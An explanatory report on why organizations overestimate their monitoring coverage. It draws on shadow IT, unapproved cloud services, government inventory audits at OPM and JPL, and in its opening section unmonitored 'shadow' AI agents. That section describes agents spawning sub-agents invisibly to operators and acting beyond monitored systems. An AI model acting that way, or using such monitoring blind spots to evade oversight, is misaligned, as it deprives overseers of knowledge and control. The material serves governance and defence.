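# Overconfidence in oversight when systems, including AI agents, spread outside managed channels

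## How monitoring can look complete when it is not

Companies, governments and AI laboratories run large numbers of computer systems, and each has a body responsible for knowing what those systems do. For example, a bank's IT department checks laptops for malicious software, and a regulator asks firms which automated systems they use on customers. The body usually has a figure for how much it covers, and the figure is often high. It can be confident in that figure and still miss much of what it oversees. This is largely because it measures coverage against its own list, so the calculation leaves out any system that isn't on the list.

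### Terms

An *overseer* is the body responsible for knowing what a population of systems does, such as an IT department, an AI lab, an auditor or a regulator. For example, when a teacher at a secondary school needs a laptop, she asks the school's IT office, which orders the machine, sets it up and records it in a list called an *inventory*. Her request goes through a *managed channel*, a route by which the overseer learns of new systems. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) recommends that an inventory list each device's hardware address, name, owner and department, and whether the device has approval to connect.

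Other devices and services reach the school without going through the office. A science teacher plugs in a printer from home, the caretaker fits a smart doorbell, and one department keeps pupils' coursework in somebody's personal cloud account. The systems in use that didn't come through a managed channel are the *unmanaged population*. Workplaces commonly call them *shadow IT*, meaning hardware, software or cloud services that staff use without the IT department's approval or knowledge. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre includes printers, doorbells and personal cloud storage among its examples in *Shadow IT* (2023), and adds that malice is rarely the cause. Staff usually turn to shadow IT because they have work to do and the official route is slow or missing.

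*Asset discovery* means searching a network or its records for systems that the inventory may lack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) describes two common methods. One is to try every address on the network and see which ones respond, which is feasible only on smaller networks. The other is to watch traffic for devices that have not appeared before. Either method could find the science teacher's printer, but neither would list the coursework, because it is stored on another company's computers. Discovery can also recover systems that were added properly but later dropped off the management tool, which CISA notes can happen through inactivity, so an unmanaged system is not always one that was never known.

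An *AI agent* is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that plans and books a holiday for its user. A chatbot that only suggests hotels would not count. To find agents on office computers, *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies a stricter test. The software must reach a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have its own tools to carry them out. A commercial coding assistant meets this test, and so does a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst wrote for herself. The script is hard to count because it has no installer, so it does not appear in an inventory of installed products, and it may run for only a few seconds at a time. If it runs without the knowledge of the organization's IT or security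 staff, it is a *shadow agent*.

### Two ways to calculate coverage

Two different fractions go by the name of coverage:

$$\text{reported coverage} = \frac{\text{monitored systems}}{\text{known systems}} \qquad\qquad \text{true coverage} = \frac{\text{monitored systems}}{\text{all systems that exist}}$$

Suppose an overseer monitors 950 of the 1,000 systems in its inventory and reports 95% coverage. If another 1,500 systems exist that it does not know about, true coverage is 950 out of 2,500, or 38%. Every figure on the overseer's dashboard is the same either way, because the dashboard covers only the systems in the inventory.

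True coverage equals reported coverage multiplied by the share of existing systems that the inventory contains, here 95% × 40%. An overseer can calculate reported coverage from its own records but needs outside information to learn how much the inventory misses. Systems missing from the inventory also tend to go unmonitored, because overseers use the inventory to decide where to install monitoring. CISA calls asset visibility a prerequisite for deciding where to install detection software.

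Searching for unknown systems can lower reported coverage, at least until monitoring catches up, which is a problem for anyone judged on that figure. If the overseer in the example monitors the last 50 known systems, reported coverage rises to 100% and true coverage rises from 38% to 40%. If it instead searches and finds 500 of the unknown systems before it has time to monitor them, reported coverage falls to 950/1,500, or 63%, while true coverage stays at 38%.

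Actual metrics mix the two denominators. In the scoring scheme that CIS publishes for its inventory control, the "accuracy score" is the share of devices on a wider detected list that also appear in the inventory, which is fairly close to the second factor above. But the "completeness score" is the percentage of inventory entries with all their details filled in, so an inventory that omits half the devices in a building can still score 100%. A manager who reads "completeness: 100%" on a summary page would need to know the formula to avoid concluding that every device is listed.

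Even the better of these scores counts only the systems that a scan detects. Suppose a scan detects 1,600 of the 2,500 systems, including all 1,000 in the inventory. The accuracy score is 1,000/1,600, or 62.5%, but the inventory contains only 40% of all the systems. The score leaves out the 900 systems that both the inventory and the scan missed.

### When unknown systems keep arriving

So far the number of unknown systems has been fixed. In practice systems arrive and leave all the time. Let $a$ be the number of unmanaged systems that appear each month. Each month the overseer discovers a fraction $d$ of the unknown stock, and users retire a further fraction $r$ without the overseer ever having known. If $U_t$ is the unknown stock in month $t$, then

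$$U_{t+1} = U_t + a - (d + r)\,U_t .$$

The stock of unknown systems stops changing when arrivals equal departures, which happens at $U = a/(d+r)$. With 40 arrivals a month and $d = r = 0.1$, an unknown system lasts five months on average before somebody finds it or switches it off, so the stock settles at 40 × 5 = 200.

If arrivals double to 80, the number of unknown systems rises toward 400, with about half of the increase coming in the first three months. Assume that known systems go out of service as fast as the overseer discovers unknown ones, so the known list stays at 1,000 systems, with 950 monitored. True coverage then falls from 79% to 68%, while reported coverage stays at 95%.

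| Case | Unknown stock | Systems discovered per month | True coverage | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 arrivals, $d = 0.1$ | 200 | 20 | 79% | 95% |
| 80 arrivals, $d = 0.1$ | 400 | 40 | 68% | 95% |
| 80 arrivals, $d = 0.3$ | 200 | 60 | 79% | 95% |
| 40 arrivals, no searching | 400 | 0 | 68% | 95% |

The number of systems discovered each month does change, and the overseer can see it, but it is hard to interpret. It doubles when arrivals double, which is bad news, and it also rises when the overseer searches better, which is good news. An overseer that stops searching discovers nothing and ends up exactly as badly off as one whose arrivals have doubled. As the third row shows, to hold the unknown stock at 200 after arrivals double, the overseer has to find three times as large a fraction of it every month.

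Canale and Soulis use an equation of the same form for unapproved tools. In their version, $N$ employees each adopt $\kappa$ tools a month, a fraction $\delta$ of these tools disappears each month, and the total settles at $\kappa N/\delta$. Their $\delta$ combines tools that the organization finds and phases out with tools that people abandon. Keeping $d$ and $r$ separate is useful because only $d$ depends on the overseer's effort. $d$ also depends on how the overseer treats staff. The NCSC warns that staff who expect blame stop mentioning their workarounds, which leaves the organization with even less visibility.

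Canale and Soulis also consider unknown systems that create more unknown systems. An agent can write scripts, schedule jobs and set up other agents, and nobody has approved those either. Suppose every 100 unknown systems in the example create 10 more each month. The net monthly loss is then 10% instead of 20%, and the stock settles at 40/0.1 = 400, as if arrivals had doubled. At 20 new systems per 100 it never settles, and above that it grows exponentially. This threshold is useful to know, but it isn't a forecast. Canale and Soulis say that their parameter values are illustrative and that they know of no measurement of how fast agents create further agents without a human involved. They also note that a real organization would run into limits of attention and computing budget that a linear model leaves out.

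There is better evidence that the arrival rate can be very high. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that US Defense Department staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, or over 20,000 a week, using a tool on GenAI.mil, the department's approved AI platform. An official could supply the number because all of these agents came through one managed channel, which also recorded 1.1 million sessions with them. The count excludes anything the same people may have built elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reported in September 2026 that the British agency expected unapproved AI to persist because employees adopt new services faster than organizations can assess them and offer alternatives.

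### What "visibility" can mean

Overseers seldom state what fraction of AI agents they monitor. They are more likely to claim *visibility*, which Chan and colleagues define as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use agents. In ordinary use, the word combines three claims that need different evidence: that the overseer knows a system exists, records what it does, and can judge or stop its behavior. A school's IT office may know about every laptop but keep no log of what any of them does, or it may keep logs that no one reads in time to prevent a leak of exam papers.

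Official advice on AI agents already treats knowing which agents exist, recording what they do and being able to intervene as separate jobs. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts issued joint guidance that tells organizations to keep a registry of agents and to "periodically reconcile the registry against the live set of agents". It asks for comprehensive logs in another place, and in a third for points where a human can approve an action or interrupt a task in progress.

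For AI agents, recording may be the easiest of the three. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design an agent to log its own activity automatically and in detail, which nobody can do with a human employee. It still finds visibility limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that the logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, that an agent's tools may act outside what the organization monitors, and that the process can move faster than people can follow. An overseer in that position has a detailed record but little ability to assess it in time.

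Another difficulty in stopping an agent is that it can start others. Chan and colleagues observed that halting the harm might require intervening on these sub-agents too, and that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created one. The 2026 guidance still describes agents that spawn sub-agents in ways "not always visible to operators". An inventory of agents can therefore go out of date even when no employee has done anything.

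The three abilities do not always depend on one another. A firewall log may hold the traffic of a machine that appears on no list, so an overseer can have a record of a system it doesn't know exists. An overseer can also control agents it doesn't know about. The same guidance recommends refusing access to any agent missing from the registry, which blocks even agents that nobody has identified. But this rule works only where the organization enforces it, and a shadow agent that reads files through its user's own account may never be checked against the registry.

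### Overconfidence and the need for a separate count

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate three things that researchers had all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly believing that you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure of your estimate. An overseer that believes it monitors 95% of its systems but actually monitors 38% is overestimating. If it was also very confident that the figure was at least 90%, it is overprecise too.

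Judging someone overconfident requires a true score to compare with their estimate. A student's guess at their quiz score can be shown to be too high only if someone marks the quiz. Similarly, an overseer is overconfident when its confidence is higher than an independent count of systems supports. A count is independent if it locates systems without relying on the overseer's own inventory. An audit that samples from that inventory will miss every system the inventory omits.

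People can overestimate how well they did without being vain. In Moore and Healy's model, a person estimates their score by combining what they expected beforehand with a rough feeling for how it went. Someone who expected a five and feels they got a three might reasonably guess four. So on average, people who did badly overestimate their scores and people who did well underestimate them, even though everyone is reasoning sensibly. The model assumes that the rough feeling is right on average, which seems too generous for overseers. Unknown systems raise no alerts on the dashboard and fail no scheduled checks, so the evidence that reaches overseers makes monitoring look more complete than it is.

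High confidence in oversight can coexist with unknown agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents within the year. But confidence alone doesn't show whether unknown agents are present. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with 32 people from 27 organizations connected with critical infrastructure. Nearly all described unapproved chatbot use as widespread, but they reported no evidence of shadow agents, and several rejected the idea outright. "It's just chat," one said. They may have been right, but interviews can only establish what they believed. Checking whether it was true would require a search of their networks and computers.

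Such a search can expose overconfidence even if it misses many systems. The scan detected only 1,600 of the 2,500 systems, but that is enough to show that coverage is at most 950/1,600, or 59%, well below the claimed 95%. Confirming a high figure is much harder. If the scan had detected only the 1,000 systems on the list, the inventory might be complete, or the scan might have missed the same systems the inventory did.

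## Cloud services that companies did not know they used

New office software once had to pass through the IT department, because somebody had to pay for it, install it and often run it on the company's own servers. Around 2010, this stopped being true for a large share of software. A *cloud service* runs on its provider's computers, and anyone can reach it through a browser. Michael Roling, Missouri's chief information security officer, recalled in Governing's *The Cyberthreat to Government That's Lurking in the Shadows* that people used to install programs from disks and read a manual to learn how to use them. By 2015, "anyone with a browser and a credit card" could sign up for a new tool within minutes, as Robert Dimicco of the network equipment maker Cisco told Roos (2015) in an interview for *Businesses Underestimate Shadow IT, Cisco Warns*. Many services were free, so there wasn't even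 an expense claim to show that someone was using them.

### Counting services from traffic

When an employee opens a cloud service in the office, the connection goes through the company's network. The firewall or web gateway usually logs the address, time and amount of data. An outside firm can match the logged addresses to a catalogue of known services and count how many different services appear. The count leaves out anything staff open at home or on a phone with its own data connection.

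Organizations often already had data that could help reveal these services. Missouri had long run a gateway that categorized the websites its employees visited, according to StateScoop's *One Year In*. In 2015 the state began using a cloud-monitoring tool from Skyhigh Networks, which found more than 2,500 programs and services that officials hadn't known about, in a workforce of 40,000. Roling said none of them would have guessed the number was so high.

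Cisco did the best-known counts. Its *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* compared IT departments' estimates of how many cloud services their companies used with traffic from large corporate customers in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia, which had millions of users between them. In mid-2015 the average estimate was 51 services, and the traffic showed 730. When Cisco counted again at the end of the year, the average estimate had risen to 91 and the count to 1,220.

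IT staff had become slightly better informed in those six months. Their estimate rose by 78% while the count rose by 67%, so the ratio of count to estimate fell from 14.3 to 13.4. But the number of services missing from the estimate grew from 679 to 1,129.

Cisco's headline multiples are higher than the ones its averages give. Roos reported "15 to 22 times" for the first count, and Cisco gave "up to 25 times" for the second. These may describe the most extreme customers, or somebody may have divided the new count by the old estimate, which gives 24. In mid-2015, Cisco predicted that the multiple would reach 20 by the end of the year, with more than 1,000 services per company. The average number of services did pass 1,000, but the multiple based on the averages was 13.

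The trend behind that prediction is also doubtful. Cisco wrote that the multiple had risen from 10 to 15 in the six months before the first count. According to Roos, the average count rose only 27% over about the same period, from 575 to 730. If both are right, the average estimate fell from about 58 to about 51. This is probably because different customers supplied the estimates each time, rather than because IT departments got worse at guessing.

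### Other counts

Skyhigh found a similar ratio in the public sector. Its *Cloud Adoption & Risk in Government Report* (2015) used data from 200,000 users at government organizations in the United States and Canada. The average organization used 721 cloud services, and its IT department knew of 61. In the next set of figures, published in StateTech's *Reality Check* (2015), the count was 742, while leaders believed it was 60 to 70.

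The security company Symantec found a wider gap between how many cloud apps companies used and how many their chief information officers thought they used. Sullivan's *CIOs have no clue how many cloud apps their employees use* cites Symantec's figure of 928 apps at the average company at the end of 2016. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CIOs greatly underestimate how many cloud apps their organization uses, report finds*, most chief information officers thought they had 30 to 40. SecurityWeek reported 1,232 apps for the first half of 2017, and Symantec's *2018 Shadow Data Report* (2018) put the number at 1,516, while the officers' estimate stayed at 30 to 40.

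In Symantec's *Cloud Security Threat Report* (2019), the average organization's estimate of how many apps its employees used jumped to 452, against a count of 1,807. IT departments are unlikely to have learned of 400 more apps in about a year. The estimate of 452 came from a survey of 1,250 security decision-makers, and a change in the question or the respondents could easily produce a jump of that size.

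### Which part of the finding survives

All three companies sold products to address this problem. Cisco's first post ends by recommending a Cisco assessment, and the Skyhigh report and Symantec's 2018 report both end by offering a free one. Because a high count helps to sell such products, the companies had a reason to prefer broad counting rules.

Their customers were not a random sample either. Companies that suspect they have a problem are more likely to order a count, which would make the averages too high for companies in general. But Symantec warned that many of its customers had already reduced their risks, so other companies might look worse. In 2019, the beliefs came from the survey and the counts came from Symantec's own data, so the people guessing didn't necessarily work at the companies in the count. SecurityWeek's *IT Pros Underestimate Number of Cloud Apps in Their Environments*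 has a cleaner comparison from Netflix, which thought before an audit that it used perhaps 50 to 100 cloud providers. The audit found over 600.

The biggest weakness in these counts is how they define a service. Skyhigh's lists for government include Facebook and YouTube, and its average of 721 includes 24 tracking services. Web pages load trackers automatically, so an employee can "use" one without having heard of it. Cisco's headline referred to services that "store critical company data", but a traffic log shows only that somebody connected. A site that one person visited once can count the same as the payroll system. An IT manager who says "about 50" is probably thinking of software the company relies on. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that SecurityWeek reported, 165 IT and security staff gave an average of only 23. Some of the gap between such answers and the logged counts therefore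 comes from different ideas of what counts as a service.

Cisco listed the average number of services in eight business categories, such as online storage, office productivity, finance and marketing, and these add up to 478. Even if the other 742 services were all trivial, the count would still be about five times the estimate of 91. This correction is rough, since the finance category includes banking websites.

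*The Department of Energy's Management of Cloud Computing Activities* (2014) provides a stricter check, by auditors with no tool to sell. The department's chief information officer had reported 44 cloud projects to the White House budget office. The department's Office of Inspector General found at least 130 at 24 federal and contractor sites, counting only systems that were already operational. The figure of 44 came from a *data call*, a request for each part of the department to report what it had. Many parts never answered, and the chief information officer's staff did not check the answers that came in. Headquarters officials at the Office of Science, which had most of the projects, did not know about all the services their laboratories had bought.

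Inspectors general reviewed 19 US agencies in the same period, and Federal News Network reports that 9 of them lacked an accurate and complete inventory of their cloud systems. The inspectors general partly blamed manual reporting and inconsistent definitions of "cloud".

| Source | Believed or reported | Counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, mid-2015 | 51 | 730 | 14 |
| Cisco, end of 2015 | 91 | 1,220 | 13 |
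| Skyhigh, public sector, end of 2014 | 61 | 721 | 12 |
| Sullivan on Symantec, end of 2016 | 30–40 | 928 | 23–31 |
| Symantec, 2018 | 30–40 | 1,516 | 38–51 |
| Symantec, 2019 | 452 | 1,807 | 4 |
| Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2014 | 44 | at least 130 | at least 3 |

The ratios run from 3 to 51, so no single one is very reliable. But every count was at least about three times what the overseer believed or reported. Even under the auditors' narrow definition, the department's list included only about a third of its cloud projects. The counts support the claim that IT departments missed most of the services in use, but the "14 times" figure mostly reflects how Cisco counted.

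### Why staff go around the IT department

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic works. The two most common causes, each discussed in 41% of the works, were official systems that did not do what staff needed and a lack of understanding between the IT department and the rest of the business. Slow IT departments came up in 21%. These percentages measure how often researchers discussed a cause, which may differ from how often it leads employees to act. As an example of how slow official IT could be, the average US federal agency took 18 months to specify and buy new software, according to IT Business Edge's *Study Examines Government Cloud Adoption and Shadow IT*.

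Haag and colleagues doubted that improving the official system would stop anyone from using shadow systems. Their study, which Klotz and colleagues reviewed, found that users and non-users of shadow systems considered the official system equally useful. Another study in the review found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so.

Other employees know the risks of unapproved software and use it anyway. Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, surveyed 450 employees of a large professional services firm in the Netherlands and interviewed 32. The firm had a clear policy, taught it to new staff and regularly checked employees' software against a blocklist. Every type of shadow IT still appeared across its departments and ranks. Interviewees often combined cautious and relaxed attitudes, and many who recognized serious risks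 did not act on them. The researchers give the example of an employee who uses an unapproved storage service because a client wants the files sent that way. Refusing would protect the firm's data but put some strain on its relationship with the client, and the employee has to decide on the spot.

Shadow IT can also be good for the organization. Klotz and colleagues found productivity gains in 33% of the works they reviewed and more innovation in 25%. In one company, employees built a web platform that let sales representatives and engineers handle construction drawings, schedule orders and calculate prices. The same review also describes the risks of systems that nobody else knows about. Often only one or two people understand such a system, and if they leave, work that depends on it may stop. Security risks came up in 33% of the works, and staff and IT departments see them differently. In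 one study, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of ten business managers were concerned.

Much of the danger comes from secrecy, which an organization can remove without removing the software. Klotz and colleagues use the term *business-managed IT* for systems that a department runs itself with the IT department's knowledge. A shadow system becomes business-managed IT once the IT department discovers it and lets it continue. Missouri took roughly this approach, blocking the high-risk services it found and approving low-risk ones that didn't duplicate something it already had.

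### Whether bans reduce the practice or hide it

Some companies try to block a cloud service and fail, and an IT department that thinks it has blocked a service has less reason to look for it. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that more than half of companies meant to block Apple's iCloud, but usage data showed that only 9% did. In Skyhigh's government figures, the intended block rate for Dropbox was 80% and the actual rate was 16%. Skyhigh attributed this to services adding new web addresses that the filters don't recognize and to exceptions for one group spreading to others. The intended rates came from a survey and the actual rates from customers' traffic, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

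Other bans work technically but lead people to hide their use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some whose employers banned generative AI said they used it secretly. One participant with some authority over colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to their use and expected to do so again. These workers may have more reason than most to break a ban, because the tools can make up for software that is awkward to use without sight.

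*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) found that people who use ChatGPT at work used it for about the same number of tasks whatever type of policy their company had. The one exception was a marginal effect in the unexpected direction. People used it for slightly more tasks where their employer restricted how they could use it. The paper predicts, but did not measure, that a ban on ChatGPT would probably send employees to other chatbots that nobody has vetted. Stronger evidence would require counting chatbot traffic before and after a ban, preferably including traffic from personal phones.

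A ban can reduce the shadow IT that staff adopt without reducing the number of systems unknown to the overseer. In the earlier example, 40 new systems a month left 200 unknown. Suppose a ban cuts new systems to 30 a month but makes staff so secretive that the overseer finds only 5% of the unknown systems each month instead of 10%, while users still retire 10%. Monthly discoveries would fall from 20 to 10, which would make the ban look successful to anyone tracking them, but the number of unknown systems would stay at 30/0.15 = 200.

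Klotz and colleagues generally advise against banning unofficial tools completely, but accept that a ban may be reasonable for critical processes and heavily regulated businesses. They also suggest that if the IT department supports these tools, staff may come to it for help and reveal what they use.

### Recent measurements

Institutions that don't ban unapproved software can still be unaware of what their staff use, as schools and universities show. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026) surveyed American educators and administrators and found 494 different unapproved apps among them. That figure is a total across all participants, so it isn't comparable with Cisco's per-company averages. Only three administrators said that their institution clearly prohibited shadow IT, and 13 described case-by-case decisions. Fewer than a third of educators knew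 of any policy, and 22 of them knowingly disregarded it. Seven administrators had recommended unapproved software to educators, citing a lack of resources.

Unapproved chatbots are now a large part of shadow IT. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones (70% against 42%). In the same survey, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Canale and Soulis also cite IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which only 37% of organizations had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use.

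The 44% figure may well be too low because it depends on people admitting to something they often hide. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own generative AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's use. Traffic logs don't depend on self-reports, but they record only the chatbots that staff open on the company network, not those they open on their own phones.

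FCW's *Watchdog dings Energy Dept over cloud security* (2023) reported that the Energy Department's inspector general had found 627 file-sharing accounts that were tied to headquarters email addresses but that the department did not manage. In May 2026 the inspector general's office published highlights of an audit by the accounting firm KPMG, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). Twelve years after the count of 130, the department still had not completed a comprehensive inventory of its information systems. KPMG also recommended that the department check that what its offices report in data calls is complete and accurate. Data calls were the method that had produced the figure of 44.

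## Devices missing from government network inventories

A data call finds only what people remember to report. An overseer can also find laptops, servers and printers through the network, because these devices need an address on it and the overseer usually runs it. US federal agencies have done this for years, but their inspectors general, who audit agencies independently of the managers, still report incomplete inventories.

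### Four ways to build an inventory

The simplest method is registration, where whoever buys or installs a device enters it in a list. The entry can include information that no machine can detect, such as who owns the device and what it is for. But a register depends on people filling it in. It also tends to list devices long after they have been scrapped, because people have little reason to report a disposal.

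An IT department can also install management software on each device. The software reports back over the internet, even from a laptop that never leaves an employee's home. It can't reveal a device the department has never handled, and many printers, cameras and sensors can't run it.

A network scan tries each address in turn and needs no help from a device's owner, but it misses devices that are switched off, connected to another network or set to ignore its messages. The time a scan takes depends on the addressing system. Under IPv4, the older of the two systems in use, an office might have a block of 65,536 addresses, and a scan that tries 1,000 a second would finish in about a minute. Under IPv6, a single standard subnet has $2^{64}$ addresses, and a scan at the same rate would take more than 500 million years.

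Traffic analysis can detect a device that doesn't respond to scans, but only if the device's data passes a sensor on the network. Two machines in the same room could exchange files for months without their traffic passing one.

The table shows which methods would normally find some typical devices at a government office.

| Device | Register | Management software | Weekly scan | Traffic analysis |
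|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop that IT staff set up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same laptop, used only at home | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Printer that the office bought | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Printer that an employee brought in | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same printer, connected for two days between scans | No | No | No | Yes |
| Registered spare server, switched off | Yes | No | No | No |

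No single method finds every device, so it helps to compare the results of several. If a printer responds to a scan but isn't in the register, somebody should look into it. The scan gives only an address and perhaps a guess at the type of device, so a person has to find out whose it is.

### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency, and in 2014 it also ran background investigations for security clearances. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits its computer security every year. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) reported that OPM had no accurate central inventory of the servers and databases on its network. The auditors learned this from interviews and their own scans.

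OPM recognized 47 major information systems, and the chief information officer's staff told the auditors that their Asset Management System served as a repository for servers, databases and network devices. The staff also said they would keep working to identify and document everything on the network, which implies that the repository was incomplete. The auditors did not say how many machines were missing from it.

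OPM's own scans were unlikely to find devices missing from its inventory. Staff said they scanned for vulnerabilities every month, but OPM OIG could not obtain evidence that the scans routinely covered all servers. The staff then promised to scan every device "documented in our inventory", a scope that excludes addresses where unlisted devices might be.

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that attackers had stolen sensitive personal information about millions of people. The OPM inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) acknowledged that even the most advanced network might not have stopped the attack, so OPM's lack of a complete inventory can't be assumed to have caused the breach. But the audit found that the many monitoring tools OPM bought afterward were less useful than they should have been, because OPM did not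 know everything it had to protect.

The breach also led indirectly to a second count, a "comprehensive inventory" that staff compiled for a planned move of all OPM systems to new infrastructure. OPM OIG found that it differed significantly from the official list of major systems, and the auditors' main concern was that unidentified systems remained on the network. This was partly because OPM's equipment had historically been spread over six data centers, with individual offices buying and running their own systems. The chief information officer's office had little control over these systems, "assuming it knew they existed".

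The auditors and the chief information officer's staff even disagreed about which operating platforms were in use. The auditors named several that lacked a standard secure configuration. The staff disputed that these were on the network, and the auditors replied that all of them had been.

The chief information officer's staff and OPM OIG also disagreed about progress. The staff said they had closed 77% of the recommendations from audits going back to 2007. OPM OIG accepted the number but pointed out that most of the closures were many years old. The share was 43% for the yearly audits of 2013 and 2014, so the higher figure depended on the choice of denominator, as it had with coverage.

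The recommendation to build a full inventory stayed open for at least a year, from November 2014 to November 2015, though the auditors said OPM's problems had built up over decades. According to ExecutiveGov, the auditors credited the agency in November 2016 with creating an inventory of network devices, servers and databases.

### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had stricter rules than OPM. Its policy required staff to list every network-capable device in a central database, and only registered and approved devices could connect to the internal network. NASA OIG's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) reports that the network had 26,714 computer systems in December 2018, including 3,511 servers.

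To register a device at JPL, an administrator had to request a tag number, ask for the item to be added to the database, and then link it to a security plan. Of the 11 administrators that NASA OIG interviewed about a sample of systems, 8 kept their own spreadsheets and copied the information into the database from time to time. One said that he didn't regularly enter new devices because the update function sometimes failed and he later forgot. In these cases somebody at JPL knew about the device, but the security staff, who worked from the database, did not.

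The auditors tested the database for completeness using sources outside it. They chose 13 systems from Department of Homeland Security scans and reports of critical systems, then looked for each one in JPL's records. JPL had not properly recorded four of the 13 in its registry of externally accessible applications. Two of the four already had records, which JPL corrected. It created a record for the third and cut off outside access to the fourth, which did not meet the registry's criteria. The auditors picked the 13 by judgment rather than at random, so four in 13 is not an estimate for the whole network.

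By then an attacker had exploited the gap. In April 2018 JPL discovered an intruder who had been on its network for about ten months. The intruder had used an outside partner's account and targeted an unauthorized Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The intruder reached two of JPL's three main networks and took about 500 megabytes of data from 23 files, two of which held export-controlled information about a Mars mission. In May, NASA's Johnson Space Center temporarily disconnected from the gateway it shared with JPL because its staff feared the intruder could send malicious signals to human space flight missions.

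The unregistered Raspberry Pi was only one of several weaknesses. JPL had not properly separated its partners' systems from one another, and one of the four machines the attacker compromised lacked a patch for a known flaw. A complete register might have revealed the Pi, but it would not have fixed either of these other weaknesses.

JPL also scanned its whole network at least once a month. If the Pi was connected throughout the intrusion, about ten scans took place in that time. Either they missed it, or they detected it and nobody acted on the mismatch with the register. The second is quite possible, because the scans looked for open ports and missing patches, and a Pi with up-to-date software might not have raised a warning. A warning could also have gone unnoticed, since the security plans covering the 13 sampled systems had 5,406 unresolved tickets, about 86% of them rated high or critical.

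Activity logs also provided little protection. NASA OIG found that 9 of the 11 administrators thought they no longer had to review their logs once the logs were sent to a central tool, while the central security staff regarded the administrators as the first line of defense. Several of the security staff acknowledged that they could not tell whether the tool was receiving all the logs it should.

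NASA remained responsible for the security of its data but relied on JPL to report incidents, because the California Institute of Technology, which ran JPL under contract, had resisted direct monitoring on privacy grounds. The auditors asked for six months of incidents that JPL had classed as not reportable. Of these 91 incidents, 17 involved malicious code, which NASA's security center believed JPL had to report.

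In October 2018, JPL drew up a plan to correct its application registry by the end of June 2019. So the records remained unreliable for more than a year after the intruder was found.

### Scanning on a schedule

In October 2022 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 23-01, which ordered federal civilian agencies to find out what is on their networks. CISA said the SolarWinds intrusions, in which attackers got into agencies through a common network-management product, had made clear how much it could not see. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, each agency had to run automated discovery every 7 days from April 2023, covering at least its IPv4 addresses, and start a check for vulnerabilities every 14 days.

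A device left off a register can stay off it for as long as the device exists. The JPL administrator forgot to enter a machine, and nothing in the process reminded him. A weekly scan repeats the check, and it can find a device even if the owner has never heard of the register. If the device is permanently connected, switched on and within the scan's reach, the wait for the next scan averages three and a half days. Scans are less reliable for brief connections. A device that connects for two days has only a two-in-seven chance, or 29%, of being there when a weekly scan runs.

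Repeating a scan doesn't help find devices it can never reach. In the earlier example, 40 unmanaged systems arrived each month and users retired 10% of the unknown ones each month, so without any searching the unknown stock settled at 400. Suppose a weekly scan can reach 30 of every 40 new systems and finds them the first time it runs after they arrive. At any moment only three or four of the reachable systems are unknown, but the other ten a month build up to 10/0.1 = 100. Daily scans would find most of the three or four sooner but none of the 100. The overseer would see 30 discoveries a month, all within days of arrival, and could easily conclude that it was finding everything.

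The directive doesn't cover some of what a scan misses. CISA excludes *containers*, which are packaged programs that may run only briefly, and online software that another company manages. Most of the cloud services that Missouri discovered in 2015 would therefore not count. CISA also excludes physically separate guest wireless networks and *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to any other network. It warns that agencies often call a network air-gapped when it is actually connected, so they can still leave devices out of the scan by mistake.

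Other devices fall under the directive but are hard to find. These include IPv6 devices, since the minimum sweep covers only IPv4, and laptops that leave the office, which a scan of the office's addresses won't reach. To find those laptops, an agency needs management software already installed on them.

### Whether mandatory discovery narrowed the gap

Weekly scans have probably reduced the number of unknown devices at agencies that run them properly and follow up on the results. The evidence is indirect, because there don't seem to be published counts of missing devices from before and after the directive. The best measure would be the share of devices found in each scan that were not already in the agency's inventory, tracked from the first scans in 2023.

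CISA asks agencies to report performance data such as when each vulnerability scan ran, whether the scan could log in to the devices it checked, and when the scanning software was last updated. An agency could score well on all of these while a whole building lay outside its scans. The 14-day rule also requires agencies to start a new scan even if the last one hasn't finished, because scanning a large network can take longer than two weeks. This allowance is sensible, but an agency can meet the deadline without having checked everything.

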